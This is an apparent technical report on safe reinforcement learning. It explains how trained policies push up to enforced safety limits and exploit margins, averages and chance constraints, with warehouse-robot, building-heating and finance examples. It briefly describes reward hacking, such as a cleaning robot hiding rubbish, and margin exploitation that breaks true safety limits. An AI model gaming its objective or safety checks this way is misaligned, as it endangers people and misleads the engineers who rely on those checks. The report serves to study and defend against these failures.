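# How learned policies exploit the conservative margins built into safety constraints

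## Safety constraints and the margins built into them

A safety constraint is a condition that a machine must meet whatever else it is doing. For example, a mobile robot must keep a set distance from people, and an aircraft must stay above a minimum altitude. Engineers usually make the condition in the software somewhat stricter than the one they care about, because sensors misread, models of the machine are approximate, and things happen that nobody modelled. The difference between the two conditions is a safety margin, the same idea as rating a lift for fewer passengers than its cable could hold.

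Safety margins are much older than machine learning, but a trained policy may now have to operate inside them. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm improves a machine's behaviour by trial and error, keeping whatever earns a higher score. The central question of this report is whether a margin that engineers sized for ordinary error still protects people once an algorithm has searched a very large number of behaviours for the one that scores best within the constraint.

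### Reward, cost and a limit on cost

A policy is a rule, usually a trained neural network, that chooses an action from what the system observes. After each action, the training program assigns a number called the reward. A delivery robot, for example, might earn one point per parcel. Training adjusts the network to raise the expected total reward over a run. Most formulations give later rewards less weight by multiplying each by a power of a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1.

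Safety could go into the same number, as a deduction for every near miss, but then somebody has to decide how many parcels a near miss is worth. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) keeps a second account instead. Each step also produces a cost, say 1 if the robot is too close to a person and 0 if it is not, and the designer sets a limit $d$ on the expected total. Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, write the problem as

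$$\max_{\pi} J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $J_R(\pi)$ its expected cumulative reward and $J_C(\pi)$ its expected cumulative cost. With several kinds of cost, each gets its own limit. For a sense of scale, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated robots on navigation tasks with limits of 10 and 25, and on tasks with a speed restriction with limits of 25 and 400.

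"Expected" in that formula means averaged over runs, so a policy can satisfy the constraint despite a disastrous run. With a limit of 1, a policy that incurs no cost in 99 runs and a cost of 100 in the hundredth meets the limit exactly. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen et al., 2025) criticizes CMDPs for permitting rare but catastrophic failures in single runs. Other formulations limit the probability of a large loss (a chance constraint) or the average loss over the worst runs (conditional value at risk).

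### The Lagrangian method

Standard reinforcement learning algorithms maximize one number, so the most common way to solve a CMDP merges the two accounts again, at an exchange rate that the training program keeps adjusting. That exchange rate is the Lagrange multiplier, $\lambda$. The method repeats three steps:

1. Penalize cost. Train the policy in the usual way, on reward minus $\lambda$ times cost.
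2. If the policy's measured cost exceeds the limit, raise $\lambda$.
3. If the measured cost is below the limit, lower $\lambda$, though never below zero.

One line covers the second and third steps, with $\eta$ as a small step size:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_C(\pi) - d)\big)$$

Suppose the limit is 25, the step size 0.01 and the multiplier 0.5. A batch of runs with an average cost of 45 raises the multiplier to 0.7. If the policy then becomes cautious and its average cost drops to 15, the multiplier falls to 0.6.

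In theory, enforcing the constraint through a penalty loses nothing. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) explains that the procedure converges to the best constraint-satisfying policy given unlimited data, because CMDPs have a zero duality gap. In practice, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) pointed out in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, the penalty responds late because its update only adds up past violations. The cost overshoots the limit, the penalty builds until the cost drops too far, and the cycle repeats. They reduced these swings by adding terms for the current size of the violation and for how fast the cost is changing.

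Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, found the 2020 remedy fragile because it depends on careful tuning. Their version starts from a loose limit, tightens it gradually and corrects for an estimate of the disturbances acting on the cost. It reduced the rate of violations by up to 74 percent. Spoor and colleagues compared the plain update with the 2020 one in 2,480 training runs on eight tasks and found that neither was consistently better, because the ranking changed with the task and the limit. The limit in a Lagrangian run is therefore a target that policies often exceed during training.

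### The true constraint and the enforced one

Everything so far assumes that the cost measures the right thing, but often it can do so only approximately. For example, a robot that carries goods through a warehouse must stay at least 1.0 m from every person working there. This is the true constraint, and it applies to the actual distance. The controller has only an estimate of that distance, computed from sensor readings, with a position error that is usually at most 0.3 m. The engineers therefore program the controller to keep the estimated distance at 1.5 m or more. This is the enforced constraint, the condition that the software checks. The margin is the intended gap between the two constraints, here 0.5 m.

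The margin is intended to keep the person at least 1 m away, but it doesn't guarantee this. If the controller measures 1.5 m and overestimates the distance by 0.3 m, the person is really 1.2 m away, which leaves 0.2 m to spare. The true constraint holds for any error up to 0.5 m. At an error of 0.6 m, the person is 0.9 m away and the check still passes. A bound of "usually at most 0.3 m" allows such errors and doesn't specify how often or where in the building they occur.

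A controller that works from an estimated state (position, speed and so on) can keep the estimate within the limits while the real machine exceeds them. *Output Feedback MPC with Adaptive Tubes* (2026) makes this point, then applies the usual remedy, constraint tightening, which shrinks the permitted region by a bound on the estimation error. Jahanshahi and Chen (2026), in *Control Barrier-Value Functions under Partial Observability*, describe the result for obstacle avoidance as inflating the obstacle. Their controller scores each estimated position by the least safe real position consistent with it. If that position is acceptable, so is the true one, provided that the error bound holds.

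Factory robots have a published recipe for the distance. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people, defines a protective separation distance, whose parts *Safe physical HRI* (2019) sets out:

$$S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

Here $S_h$ is how far the person walks while the robot reacts and stops, $S_r$ how far the robot travels before it starts to brake, and $S_s$ its stopping distance. $C$ is how far a body part can reach into the sensing field before the sensor detects it. The last two terms are allowances for measurement error, $Z_d$ for the person's position and $Z_r$ for the robot's.

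*Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) calculates the sum for one commercial arm, the UR10e. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers about 0.17 m during the arm's reaction time of 4 milliseconds and stopping time of 100 milliseconds. The arm, moving at up to 5 m/s, travels 0.02 m before braking and 0.05 m while stopping. The total is 0.236 m, excluding $C$ and $Z_d$, which depend on the sensor used to detect the person. A position error of 0.3 m, like the warehouse robot's, would exceed that total.

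### Three ways to set a margin

An engineer could have chosen 1.5 m by allowing for a multiple of the spread of past errors, by deciding that no error can exceed 0.5 m, or by picking a round number that felt comfortable. The software would be identical in each case, but the number would rest on a different claim, which could turn out false in a different way.

**An uncertainty bound** starts from an estimate and adds an allowance proportional to how uncertain the estimate is. For a cost with estimated value $\hat c$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ (the typical size of the error), the enforced constraint is

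$$\hat c + k\sigma \le d$$

For a minimum distance, the controller instead subtracts $k\sigma$ from the measurement. The designer chooses $k$. If errors follow a bell curve, the true cost exceeds the bound about 2 percent of the time at $k = 2$ and about 0.14 percent at $k = 3$.

Reinforcement learning algorithms can also build in a margin by planning with pessimistic cost estimates. The algorithm in *Constrained Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning* (2020) keeps a confidence interval for the reward and the cost of every action in every situation, then plans as if both were at the high end of their intervals. Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tightened such cost estimates and could guarantee that no training episode breaks the cost budget. The drawback is that their bound on the reward lost while learning grows as the budget gets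 closer to the expected cost of the safe policy from which the algorithm starts.

With enough test runs, the bound can be set without assuming that errors follow a bell curve. Jahanshahi and Chen do this with conformal prediction, which takes the bound directly from recorded errors. They run the system many times with the true position known, record the largest error in each run and sort these values. With 99 runs and an accepted failure rate of 5 percent, the bound is the 95th smallest value, and the error in a new run stays below it at every sampling time with probability at least 95 percent. This holds only if the new run comes from the same process as the recorded ones, including the same controller. The 95 percent is also an average over runs, so the probability can be lower in a particular place or situation.

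Under a **worst-case assumption**, the designer specifies a set of disturbances, and the system must stay safe for every one of them, however unlikely. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023), a review of the field, contrasts this with a probabilistic guarantee, under which failures can happen even when every modelling assumption is correct. A worst-case guarantee rules out failures for all disturbances inside the set.

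*Region of Attraction Estimation for Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2026) gives a small example with a robot that balances on two wheels. The disturbance is an unknown voltage on the motor input of at most 0.075 V in either direction. The controller plans a path for an undisturbed robot and computes how far the real one could stray from it at each future step. It then shrinks the permitted region by that amount. If the real robot stays within the computed distance of the plan, it also stays within the original limits. Benders, Ferranti and Köhler (2025), in *A Step-by-step Guide on Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, use the same reasoning for collision avoidance in mobile robots.

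For a single quantity with an upper limit, the predicted value plus the worst-case variation must not exceed the limit. In practice, the worst-case variation may be approximate. *Sensitivity-Based Tube NMPC for Cooperative Aerial Structures Under Parametric Uncertainty* (2026) computes it from a linear approximation of how the constraint responds to unknown parameters. This approximation is accurate only while the system is mildly nonlinear, so larger deviations have to be checked with simulations that use randomly drawn parameters.

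**A threshold rule** is the simplest of the three. The designer tightens the limit by a fixed amount, such as training a CMDP with a cost budget of 20 when the application can tolerate 25, or enforcing 1.5 m of clearance when people need 1.0 m. Stooke and colleagues mention in passing that a constraint may already include a safety margin. The rule needs no error model, which makes it easy to apply but hard to check, because the size of the margin isn't tied to the size of any error. Spoor and colleagues observe that practitioners often set cost limits arbitrarily.

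### Safety filters and control barrier functions

A constraint can shape a policy during training, as in a CMDP, or a separate component called a safety filter can impose it while the machine runs. The filter checks each action the policy proposes, lets safe ones through and replaces the others. Aerospace engineers call this run time assurance.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) begins with a case from May 2016. A student pilot in an F-16 fighter passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system detected the coming collision, levelled the wings and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system worked without diagnosing what had gone wrong in the cockpit. This makes the approach attractive for machine learning,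 because engineers can verify a small, simple filter and leave the large neural network behind it unverified.

A filter has to account for future violations as well as present ones. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car heading toward a wall two feet away at 100 miles per hour. The car still satisfies the constraint because it hasn't hit anything, but braking can't prevent a crash. The safe set contains only the states from which the machine can avoid every future violation, so it is usually smaller than the set of states that satisfy the constraint now. Hsu and colleagues describe an ideal filter that overrides an action only if it would take the machine out of the largest possible safe set. Computing that set exactly is infeasible for most complicated machines, so real filters use a smaller one.

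Control barrier functions are a widely used way to build a filter. The designer picks a function $h$ of the machine's state that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. A mathematical result from the 1940s says that the machine stays inside if $h$ never decreases at the boundary itself. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, present the modern condition, which applies everywhere:

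$$\dot h \ge -\alpha(h)$$

The left side is the rate at which $h$ changes, and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$. The condition allows $h$ to fall quickly far from the boundary, where $h$ is large, but only slowly near the boundary and not at all on it. At every moment, the filter solves a small optimization problem to find the action that meets the condition and is closest to the proposed action.

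For the warehouse robot, let $h$ be the measured distance minus 1.5 m, let $\alpha(h)$ equal $h$ per second, and assume that the robot can change speed almost instantly. The gap may then close at up to 2 m/s at a measured distance of 3.5 m, 0.5 m/s at 2.0 m, 0.1 m/s at 1.6 m, and not at all at 1.5 m. If an error or a sudden step by the person brings the measurement below 1.5 m, the robot must back away. Industrial cells use a cruder, related rule. In *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026), the robot's speed falls linearly from normal at the edge of a warning zone to zero at the edge of an inner zone, whichever way the robot is moving.

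Barrier functions have also been tested in flight. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) installed a filter based on them in a modified F-16. As the aircraft approaches a limit on altitude, acceleration or location, the filter gradually blends the pilot's commands with a backup manoeuvre. It held every limit in fourteen test scenarios over five flights, including some in which the pilot tried to break the limits. This is good evidence that the method works on a real machine, but fourteen scenarios with a human pilot are a small test compared with the 35 million time steps for which Spoor and colleagues trained each of their policies.

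A filter still checks only the enforced constraint. Hobbs and colleagues warn that guarantees derived from a model lapse when the real system differs significantly from the model. Guarantees that rely on measurements likewise lapse when the measurements are too inaccurate. The warehouse filter computes $h$ from the measured distance. When it stops the robot at a measured 1.5 m, the person is at least 1.2 m away if the position error is within its usual 0.3 m. If the error is larger, the person's actual distance is unknown.

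## When using a margin becomes exploiting it

A trained policy gains nothing by staying further from a safety limit than it has to. If a delivery robot's software allows it to pass a worker at a measured distance of either 1.5 m or 1.8 m, and the closer pass saves a second, training favours the closer pass. Policies therefore tend to move toward the enforced limit, where they rely on the margin to cover any error. This only avoids wasting time if the margin is large enough, but it becomes a problem when the margin is smaller than the error it has to cover.

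### Why the best policy sits at the limit

*On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) formalizes this tendency for CMDPs. The safe optimum $\pi^*$ is the policy with the highest reward among those whose expected cost is at most $d$. A policy is "tempting" if it has a higher reward than $\pi^*$, and a problem is tempting if it has at least one such policy. The warehouse robot's problem is tempting if the robot could deliver more parcels by ignoring people.

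Their Lemma 1 states that every tempting policy breaks the constraint. The proof is by contradiction, since a tempting policy that met the constraint would be a safe policy that earned more reward than the best safe policy.

Lemma 2 states that in a tempting problem the expected cost of the safe optimum equals the limit exactly:

$$J_C(\pi^*) = d$$

The proof mixes two policies. Suppose that the limit is 25 and that the safe optimum had an expected cost of only 15. Some tempting policy $\pi'$ has a higher cost, say 65. Before each run, toss a biased coin and follow $\pi'$ for the whole run with probability $p$, otherwise $\pi^*$. The mixture has an expected cost of $15 + 50p$, which reaches 25 at $p = 0.2$. In general,

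$$p = \frac{d - J_C(\pi^*)}{J_C(\pi') - J_C(\pi^*)}$$

If the safe optimum earns 100 and the tempting policy earns 150, the mixture earns 110. The mixture meets the limit and earns more than the supposed optimum, so the safe optimum can't leave 10 of the allowed cost unused.

The lemma holds only in expectation. In the mixture, one run in five has an expected cost of 65. The proof also needs a larger class of policies, which can remember the coin toss for a whole run. Liu and colleagues remark that most environments don't need this larger class, because some ordinary policy has an expected cost exactly at the limit. That is plausible but weaker than the lemma, since the policy at the limit may not be the best one.

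A distance limit applies at every moment rather than on average, but geometry leads to a similar result. When a circular keep-out zone blocks the straight line between two shelves, the shortest path runs along part of the zone's edge. A robot that earns a point per parcel will therefore spend part of its trip at exactly the 1.5 m limit.

### Back-off in plants and buildings

Process engineers deliberately run plants at constraint limits. *Advanced PID architectures for tracking changing active constraints* (Skogestad, 2026) defines an active constraint as one that a plant should hold at its maximum or minimum for the best economic result in current conditions. In one of the paper's examples, gas and liquid flow from a well whose pressure must not fall below 170 bar, because lower pressure may damage the reservoir. To maximize production, the controller opens the feed valve until the pressure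 drops to that limit or a compressor reaches full speed.

Back-off is the gap that engineers leave between the operating point and the limit. Because unused back-off at a bottleneck reduces production, Skogestad recommends setting the whole plant's flow at the bottleneck, so that tight control there can keep the back-off as small as possible.

*Constrained Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Process Optimization* (2020) trained policies against limits tightened by safety margins called back-offs. Large back-offs made the policy over-cautious, while small ones allowed higher rewards but might not keep it within the real limit. The paper recommends the smallest back-off that suffices. The designer then reduces the margin for the same economic reason that the policy moves up to the tightened limit, so little margin remains if the designer's estimate is wrong.

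*Disturbance-Adaptive Data-Driven Predictive Control* (Shi, Salzmann and Jones, 2024) simulated heating in a house, a school and an office that should be at least 21 °C when occupied. The standard controllers aim for 21.2 °C in the house and 22 °C in the other two, so that swings in temperature cause less discomfort. The study replaced them with a controller that learns from two weeks of recorded data how the building responds, then plans the cheapest heating. This controller could leave the comfort range 5 percent of the time. It came close to that limit, at 4.5, 4.2 and 4.8 percent in the house, school and office, and used 30, 11 and 27 percent less energy than the standard controllers.

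Shi and Jones (2026), in *User-specified Kelvin-hour budgets within model predictive control for energy-efficient buildings*, limited the severity of temperature violations instead of their frequency, measuring it in kelvin-hours (degrees outside the allowed range multiplied by hours). A controller with a neural-network model of a simulated house had budgets of 0.02 and 0.05 kelvin-hours per quarter-hour step and used 0.0198 and 0.0502. In an occupied Swiss home, two six-day runs with budgets of 0.015 and 0.030 ended at 0.0145 and 0.0278.

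Part of this close match comes from the design. Both controllers loosen their own temperature limits when violations have been below the allowance, and tighten them again when violations rise. But the looser limits only permit a colder room, and the controllers make it colder because that saves energy.

### Two definitions

These controllers used an allowance that somebody had deliberately given them. A safety margin is also an allowance, but it is meant for errors, and a policy can use it harmlessly only while the error stays within the margin.

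*Margin use* means that a policy operates at the enforced limit while the true constraint still holds. A robot that measures 1.5 m when the worker is actually 1.2 m away has used the margin, but nobody is in danger.

*Margin exploitation* occurs when optimization favours behaviour that satisfies the enforced constraint but breaks the true one, because the margin is too small or wrong in that situation. This excludes accidents that training did not cause. For example, a reflection from a passing forklift might cause a single 0.6 m error on an ordinary route and leave a worker 0.9 m from the robot. One way to tell the cases apart is to remove the reward for visiting a place. If the robot then stops going there, the reward was the cause. The policy does not need to know about the error or intend to exploit it, because training keeps whatever behaviour scores well.

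In a plain violation, by contrast, the policy breaks the enforced constraint itself, and the software's records show it. Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026), in *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, trained heat-pump controllers with the Lagrangian method and a violation limit of zero. Their two learners still averaged 7.5 and 12.7 kelvin-hours of violation in two-week tests, because a run could begin outside the comfort range and the building had no cooling. The multiplier, which rises while measured cost exceeds the limit, reached its ceiling in all ten training runs. Under margin exploitation, the measured cost stays within the limit, so the multiplier gives no such warning.

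Reward hacking is an error in the objective. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) defines it as a case in which the reward used for training far exceeds the true reward, and mentions a cleaning robot that hides rubbish because it earns points for visible cleanliness. In margin exploitation, the reward may be entirely correct, since the warehouse does want its parcels sooner. The two failures need separate remedies, because a robot can hack its reward while satisfying every safety constraint, and correcting the reward doesn't repair a faulty distance check.

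The opposite error is over-caution, where a constraint forbids safe and useful behaviour. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, ran a learned controller in the cooling plants of a university and a commercial building. The constraints left it no permitted action at some steps, and at others ruled out actions that the existing rule-based controller was taking. After the team worked with the equipment supplier to relax the constraints, the system still met its limits about as often as the old controller. Relaxing constraints is a sensible response to over-caution, but a margin that is too wide in most situations may be too thin in a few, and reducing it uniformly makes those worse.

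Margin exploitation requires only an existing error, unlike an outside attack, in which an adversary falsifies a reading or arranges the surroundings. An attacker could, however, look for the same error.

### Three cases

For example, a thermostat that must keep a room at 21 °C or above might aim for 21.2 °C. If its thermometer is accurate to within 0.1 °C, the room is at least 21.1 °C when the thermometer reads 21.2 °C, and this is margin use. If the thermometer reads 0.5 °C too high, the room is at 20.7 °C, so the check passes even though the true constraint is violated. This is a calibration fault rather than exploitation, because a fixed thermostat doesn't optimize anything.

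Suppose a learned controller runs two radiators, one directly below the thermometer, and is rewarded for saving energy. Heating only that radiator brings the reading to 21.2 °C with less energy, while the other end of the room stays at 20 °C. This is margin exploitation because the saving depends on the reading being wrong.

The second case is a policy that exceeds a soft limit, which penalizes violations instead of forbidding them. Suppose an application can tolerate an expected cost of 25, the designer enforces a limit of 20, and the policy averages 23. This is a plain violation of the enforced limit, visible in the training log, although the policy stays within the true limit. It still does some harm because it leaves a margin of 2 instead of 5 for estimation error.

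Only the size of the penalty keeps such an overrun smaller than the margin. When Liebeskind and colleagues set a low penalty on discomfort, the optimal plan was not to heat at all, which led to 2,390 kelvin-hours of violation. At the highest penalty in their main comparison, the same kind of planning controller led to 6.5 kelvin-hours.

The third case is the warehouse robot, which has a true limit of 1.0 m and an enforced limit of 1.5 m. Its position error is at most 0.3 m over most of the floor, but in one dim corridor, which makes up 2 percent of the floor, it always overestimates distance by 0.6 m. A worker has a bench beside this corridor. When a robot passes 0.9 m from the worker, the software measures 1.5 m and accepts the route.

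Suppose a trip takes 100 seconds by the main aisle and 80 seconds through the corridor. At one point per parcel, the aisle yields 36 points an hour and the corridor yields 45. The training program computes the cost from the measured distance and records no cost on either route, so the optimizer chooses the corridor on every trip.

An engineer who surveyed the floor evenly would find that the sensor error exceeds the margin at 2 percent of positions, and might accept that. If 2 percent of trips had used the corridor before training, 20 trips in 1,000 would have come too close to the worker. After training, all 1,000 do, even though the sensors are no worse, because the robot has learned to save 20 seconds by taking the corridor. This is margin exploitation, in which a policy benefits from going where the safety check passes but the true constraint is violated.

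### The argument and the objections to it

The warehouse example is constructed, so its value depends on how often real systems share its features. The argument behind it has four premises:

1. The enforced constraint is active, so the best policy operates at its limit.
2. The real size of the margin varies, and in some situations the error exceeds it.
3. The optimizer can reach those situations.
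4. Behaviour in those situations earns more than the best behaviour that is really safe.

If all four hold, the highest-scoring policy that passes the check breaks the true constraint. Each premise can fail.

**The constraint may not be active.** Liu and colleagues point out that if the limit exceeds any cost a policy could incur, every policy complies and ordinary reinforcement learning is enough. Conditions can also make a constraint inactive temporarily. Shi and Jones's third run in the Swiss home had a budget of 0.050 kelvin-hours per step but used only 0.0284. Mild weather had reduced heating to almost nothing for three days, and the house didn't get cold enough to use the rest of the budget. A colder week could make the same constraint active, so a trial in mild weather is weak evidence about winter.

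The argument doesn't require the constraint to be active. A robot that measures its distance from a worker as 1.6 m may be well within the software's limit, but if that measurement is 0.7 m too high, the robot is only 0.9 m away. Exploitation is more likely when the constraint is active, because the robot then has no reserve beyond the margin.

**The margin may be large enough everywhere.** This is the most serious objection. If the error never exceeds 0.5 m in any situation that a policy can bring about, a robot that measures its distance from a person as 1.5 m is always at least 1.0 m away. The optimizer then has nothing to exploit, however long it searches. In the warehouse, a margin of 0.6 m would be enough. It would raise the enforced distance to 1.6 m, so the software would reject the corridor, where the measured distance is 1.5 m. The robot would have to keep an extra 0.1 m of clearance,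 but the engineers could limit this requirement to the corridor if they knew about the problem there.

The objection is correct, but it requires a bound that covers every policy. A bound taken from typical or recorded errors is weaker, because training may change where the robot goes and what it does there. Luo and colleagues met this problem in their cooling plants. The old controller had repeated many of the same actions, so a prediction model could fit its data well without capturing the effect of actions. The model's predictions could therefore still be wrong for the new controller.

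Their safety check was an uncertainty bound, and they measured uncertainty by how much several prediction models disagreed. They state that this ensures the constraints are met if the prediction model is correct. The temperature sensors' readings also drifted over time and jumped when technicians recalibrated them, so a fixed margin covered different amounts of error on different dates.

**The optimizer may be unable to reach the places where the margin is thin.** Engineers could close the corridor, or restrict the policy to behaviour close to what the records contain. Luo and colleagues concentrated their candidate actions near the previous setting and penalized those on which their models disagreed. Such measures narrow the search but usually reduce performance somewhat. They work less well when the records include a place where the margin is thin. If the robot has often driven through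 the corridor and logged the wrong distances, driving there counts as familiar behaviour.

A region's small size does little to keep a policy from exploiting it. If early, nearly random driving covered a warehouse floor evenly for the 35 million steps that Spoor and colleagues used, a region covering 2 percent of the floor would receive 700,000 visits. The cooling controller scored up to 100,000 candidate actions at every five-minute step.

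**Reward may be no higher where the margin is thin.** If sensor errors were unrelated to reward, optimization would not favor the places where they are large. A dim corridor that saved no time would attract no extra trips, and the survey's 2 percent would remain a fair estimate of the risk. The building and cooling trials give no direct evidence on whether the two are related, because none of them compared reward in places with large and small errors.

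Still, there is reason to expect a link. An active constraint lowers the achievable reward by blocking a better option, and an error that makes the check too lenient can unblock that option. If the corridor were well lit and the error there were 0.3 m, the robot would measure 1.2 m at the worker's bench and the software would reject the route. The shortcut is available only because of the error. When an error makes the check too strict instead, the optimizer looks for another solution. So even if errors in the two directions are equally common, the search favors solutions that rely on the lenient ones.

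Lemma 1 also applies to the true constraint. The best policy that really stays 1.0 m from people earns 36 points an hour, so one that earns 45 must be breaking the true constraint, whatever the software recorded. An unexpectedly high score is therefore a reason to check a constraint with independent measurements. This test is incomplete because engineers seldom know what the best truly safe policy would earn, and a policy can break the true constraint while earning less than that.

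## Threshold rules: cost budgets, probabilities and severity

The warehouse robot could exploit its margin because a sensor reported wrong distances, but a policy can exploit a threshold rule even when every measurement is right. The rule reduces thousands of runs to one number, such as an average cost or a share of bad runs, and compares that number with a limit. Policies with the same number all pass or all fail, and training selects among the passing policies based only on reward.

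### What an average leaves free

Suppose a robot has an average cost budget of 25 per run. One policy incurs a cost of 25 in every run, while another incurs none in 95 runs out of 100 and 500 in each of the other five. Both average 25, so both comply. The Lagrangian method uses only the average cost, so it can't distinguish between them, and training favours the second policy if it earns slightly more reward.

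The budget does put a ceiling on the rare runs. Costs are never negative, so the worst 5 percent of runs can't contribute more than the whole average, and their own average is at most 25 / 0.05 = 500. The second policy reaches that ceiling. The average over the worst runs is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), and for a worst fraction $\alpha$,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) \le \frac{\mathbb{E}[C]}{\alpha}$$

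Some trained policies stay within an average cost budget even though nearly all of their cost comes from a small share of runs. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, tested each trained policy on 100 runs and averaged the cost of the ten worst. They used Safety-Gymnasium, a standard collection of simulated tasks, with a cost budget of 25 and runs of up to 1,000 time steps. In navigation tasks, each violation in a time step adds 1 to the cost. On a task in which the robot pushes a box past hazards, one method averaged about 20 per run but 204 over the worst tenth of runs. A Lagrangian method averaged 8 per run and 76 over the worst tenth. A tenth of the runs can average at most ten times the overall mean, so nearly all of each method's cost came from that tenth.

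These two policies met the average cost limit but still had high costs in their worst episodes. They gained nothing from this, since both earned almost no reward. On a simpler task, where the robot drives to a series of goals, three methods earned high rewards but clearly exceeded the budget, with average costs of 47 to 52.

A designer who worries about the tail can tighten the budget. By the inequality above, an average of at most 2.5 guarantees that the worst tenth averages no more than 25. A smaller margin may be enough. Tetteh and Fleming trained two Lagrangian methods with targets of 25, 10 and 5 on two running tasks with a speed limit. With a target of 10 or 5, one method kept the average of its worst tenth within 25 on both tasks. The other method did so on one task but failed at every target on the second task. Each result comes from only one training run.

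### A limit on how often, with none on how much

If $L$ is the loss in a run, a typical chance constraint is

$$\mathbb{P}(L > 10) \le 0.05$$

A policy that loses 11 in five runs out of 100 complies, and so does a policy that loses 1,000 in those five. If both lose nothing in the other 95 runs, the CVaR over the worst 5 percent is 11 for the first and 1,000 for the second. Only the first would comply with a CVaR limit of 20.

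Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies for a humanoid robot and a small drone. Their chance constraint sets a limit on the average score across runs, where a run scores 1 if the machine stays in the safe set throughout and 0 otherwise. A run that leaves the set by a millimetre therefore scores the same as one that ends in a crash.

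Two of Tetteh and Fleming's policies, each from a single training run, show how misleading it can be to count only the runs that exceed the budget. On a course with one hazard, the first policy exceeded the budget in 10 of 100 runs, and those ten had an average cost of 41. On a course with two hazards, the second policy exceeded it in only 6 runs, but its ten highest-cost runs averaged 116. Four of those ten stayed within the budget and contributed at most 100 to the total of 1,162, so the six that exceeded it averaged at least 177. A rule that lets 8 percent of runs exceed the budget would reject the first policy and accept the second.

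Some training methods deliberately discard the size of an overrun. *SteinGate* (Chemingui, Fan and colleagues, 2026) divides each run's cost by the budget and caps the result at 1, which treats every overrun as equally catastrophic. With a budget of 25, runs that cost 26 and 2,600 both get a value of 1.

The gap also appears within a single run. Once the loss passes 10, the run counts as a failure whatever happens next. From then on, the constraint gives a policy that can observe its accumulated loss no incentive to avoid further loss.

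### Investors under a value-at-risk limit

A theorem from finance describes what an optimizer does with such an allowance. Banks often limit value at risk, the loss that a portfolio exceeds only with a given probability $\alpha$, say 1 percent. Basak and Shapiro (2001), in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, studied an investor who must keep final wealth $W$ above a floor $F$ with high probability:

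$$\mathbb{P}(W \ge F) \ge 1-\alpha$$

The investor is risk-averse and maximizes the expected utility of wealth at a fixed date. The market is complete, which means that an investor can buy a payoff tied to any particular outcome of the economy. Let $\xi$ be the price, per unit of probability, of receiving one dollar in a given outcome. This price is highest when the economy does worst. The investor's best plan, if one exists, is

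$$W = \begin{cases} I(y\xi) & \text{if } \xi < \xi_1 \\ F & \text{if } \xi_1 \le \xi < \xi_2 \\ I(y\xi) & \text{if } \xi \ge \xi_2 \end{cases}$$

where $I(y\xi)$ is the wealth that the investor would choose at that price if there were no floor. It falls as $y\xi$ rises, and $y$ is a multiplier that keeps the plan affordable.

In good outcomes (the first line), the investor behaves like one who faces no limit. In intermediate outcomes, the investor buys just enough insurance to finish exactly at the floor. The investor buys no insurance against the worst outcomes (the third line), whose total probability is exactly $\alpha$, because they are the most expensive to insure and the limit permits this.

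Paying for the middling outcomes raises $y$, which lowers wealth on the other two lines. The investor therefore ends up poorer in the worst outcomes than with no limit. Wealth never finishes just below the floor, because every remaining loss is large.

Basak and Shapiro also prove that the limit never reduces the expected size of these extreme losses. This result assumes constant relative risk aversion (a standard form of utility), a constant interest rate and a constant reward for bearing risk. The increase was modest in their numerical examples, where losses in the worst outcomes were 101 to 110 percent of the unconstrained investor's. Losses under the value-at-risk limit were 1.01 to 16 times as large as under a rule that caps the expected size of losses below the floor.

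A chance constraint gives the optimizer a fixed allowance of failures. Protection reduces performance more in some situations than in others, so the optimizer uses the allowance where protection would reduce performance most. Suppose a warehouse robot may pass too close to people on 5 percent of its trips. Slowing down enough to be safe adds 1 second to most trips but 10 seconds to the 5 percent with a blind corner. The fastest policy that complies slows down on every trip except those with a blind corner.

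The theorem's other conclusions need further conditions. The failures are the most severe ones only if protection requires the largest sacrifice where harm is greatest, as it does in the market. They are worse than they would be without the constraint only if all situations draw on a shared budget. A delivery deadline could act as such a budget if time lost on the other trips made the robot hurry at the blind corners. The theorem understates the problem in one respect, because it assumes an investor who dislikes large losses. A policy trained on expected reward has no such aversion unless the designer puts it into the reward.

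Without that aversion, even CVaR can fail. In *Optimizing S-shaped utility and implications for risk management*, Armstrong (2017) argues that neither value at risk nor CVaR restrains traders who seek risk in the tail. Limited liability, where someone else bears losses beyond some point, is one reason traders behave this way. *The ineffectiveness of coherent risk measures* (2019) attributes the failure to scaling. Doubling a position doubles its CVaR, so a position with zero measured risk still has zero measured risk when it is made a thousand times larger.

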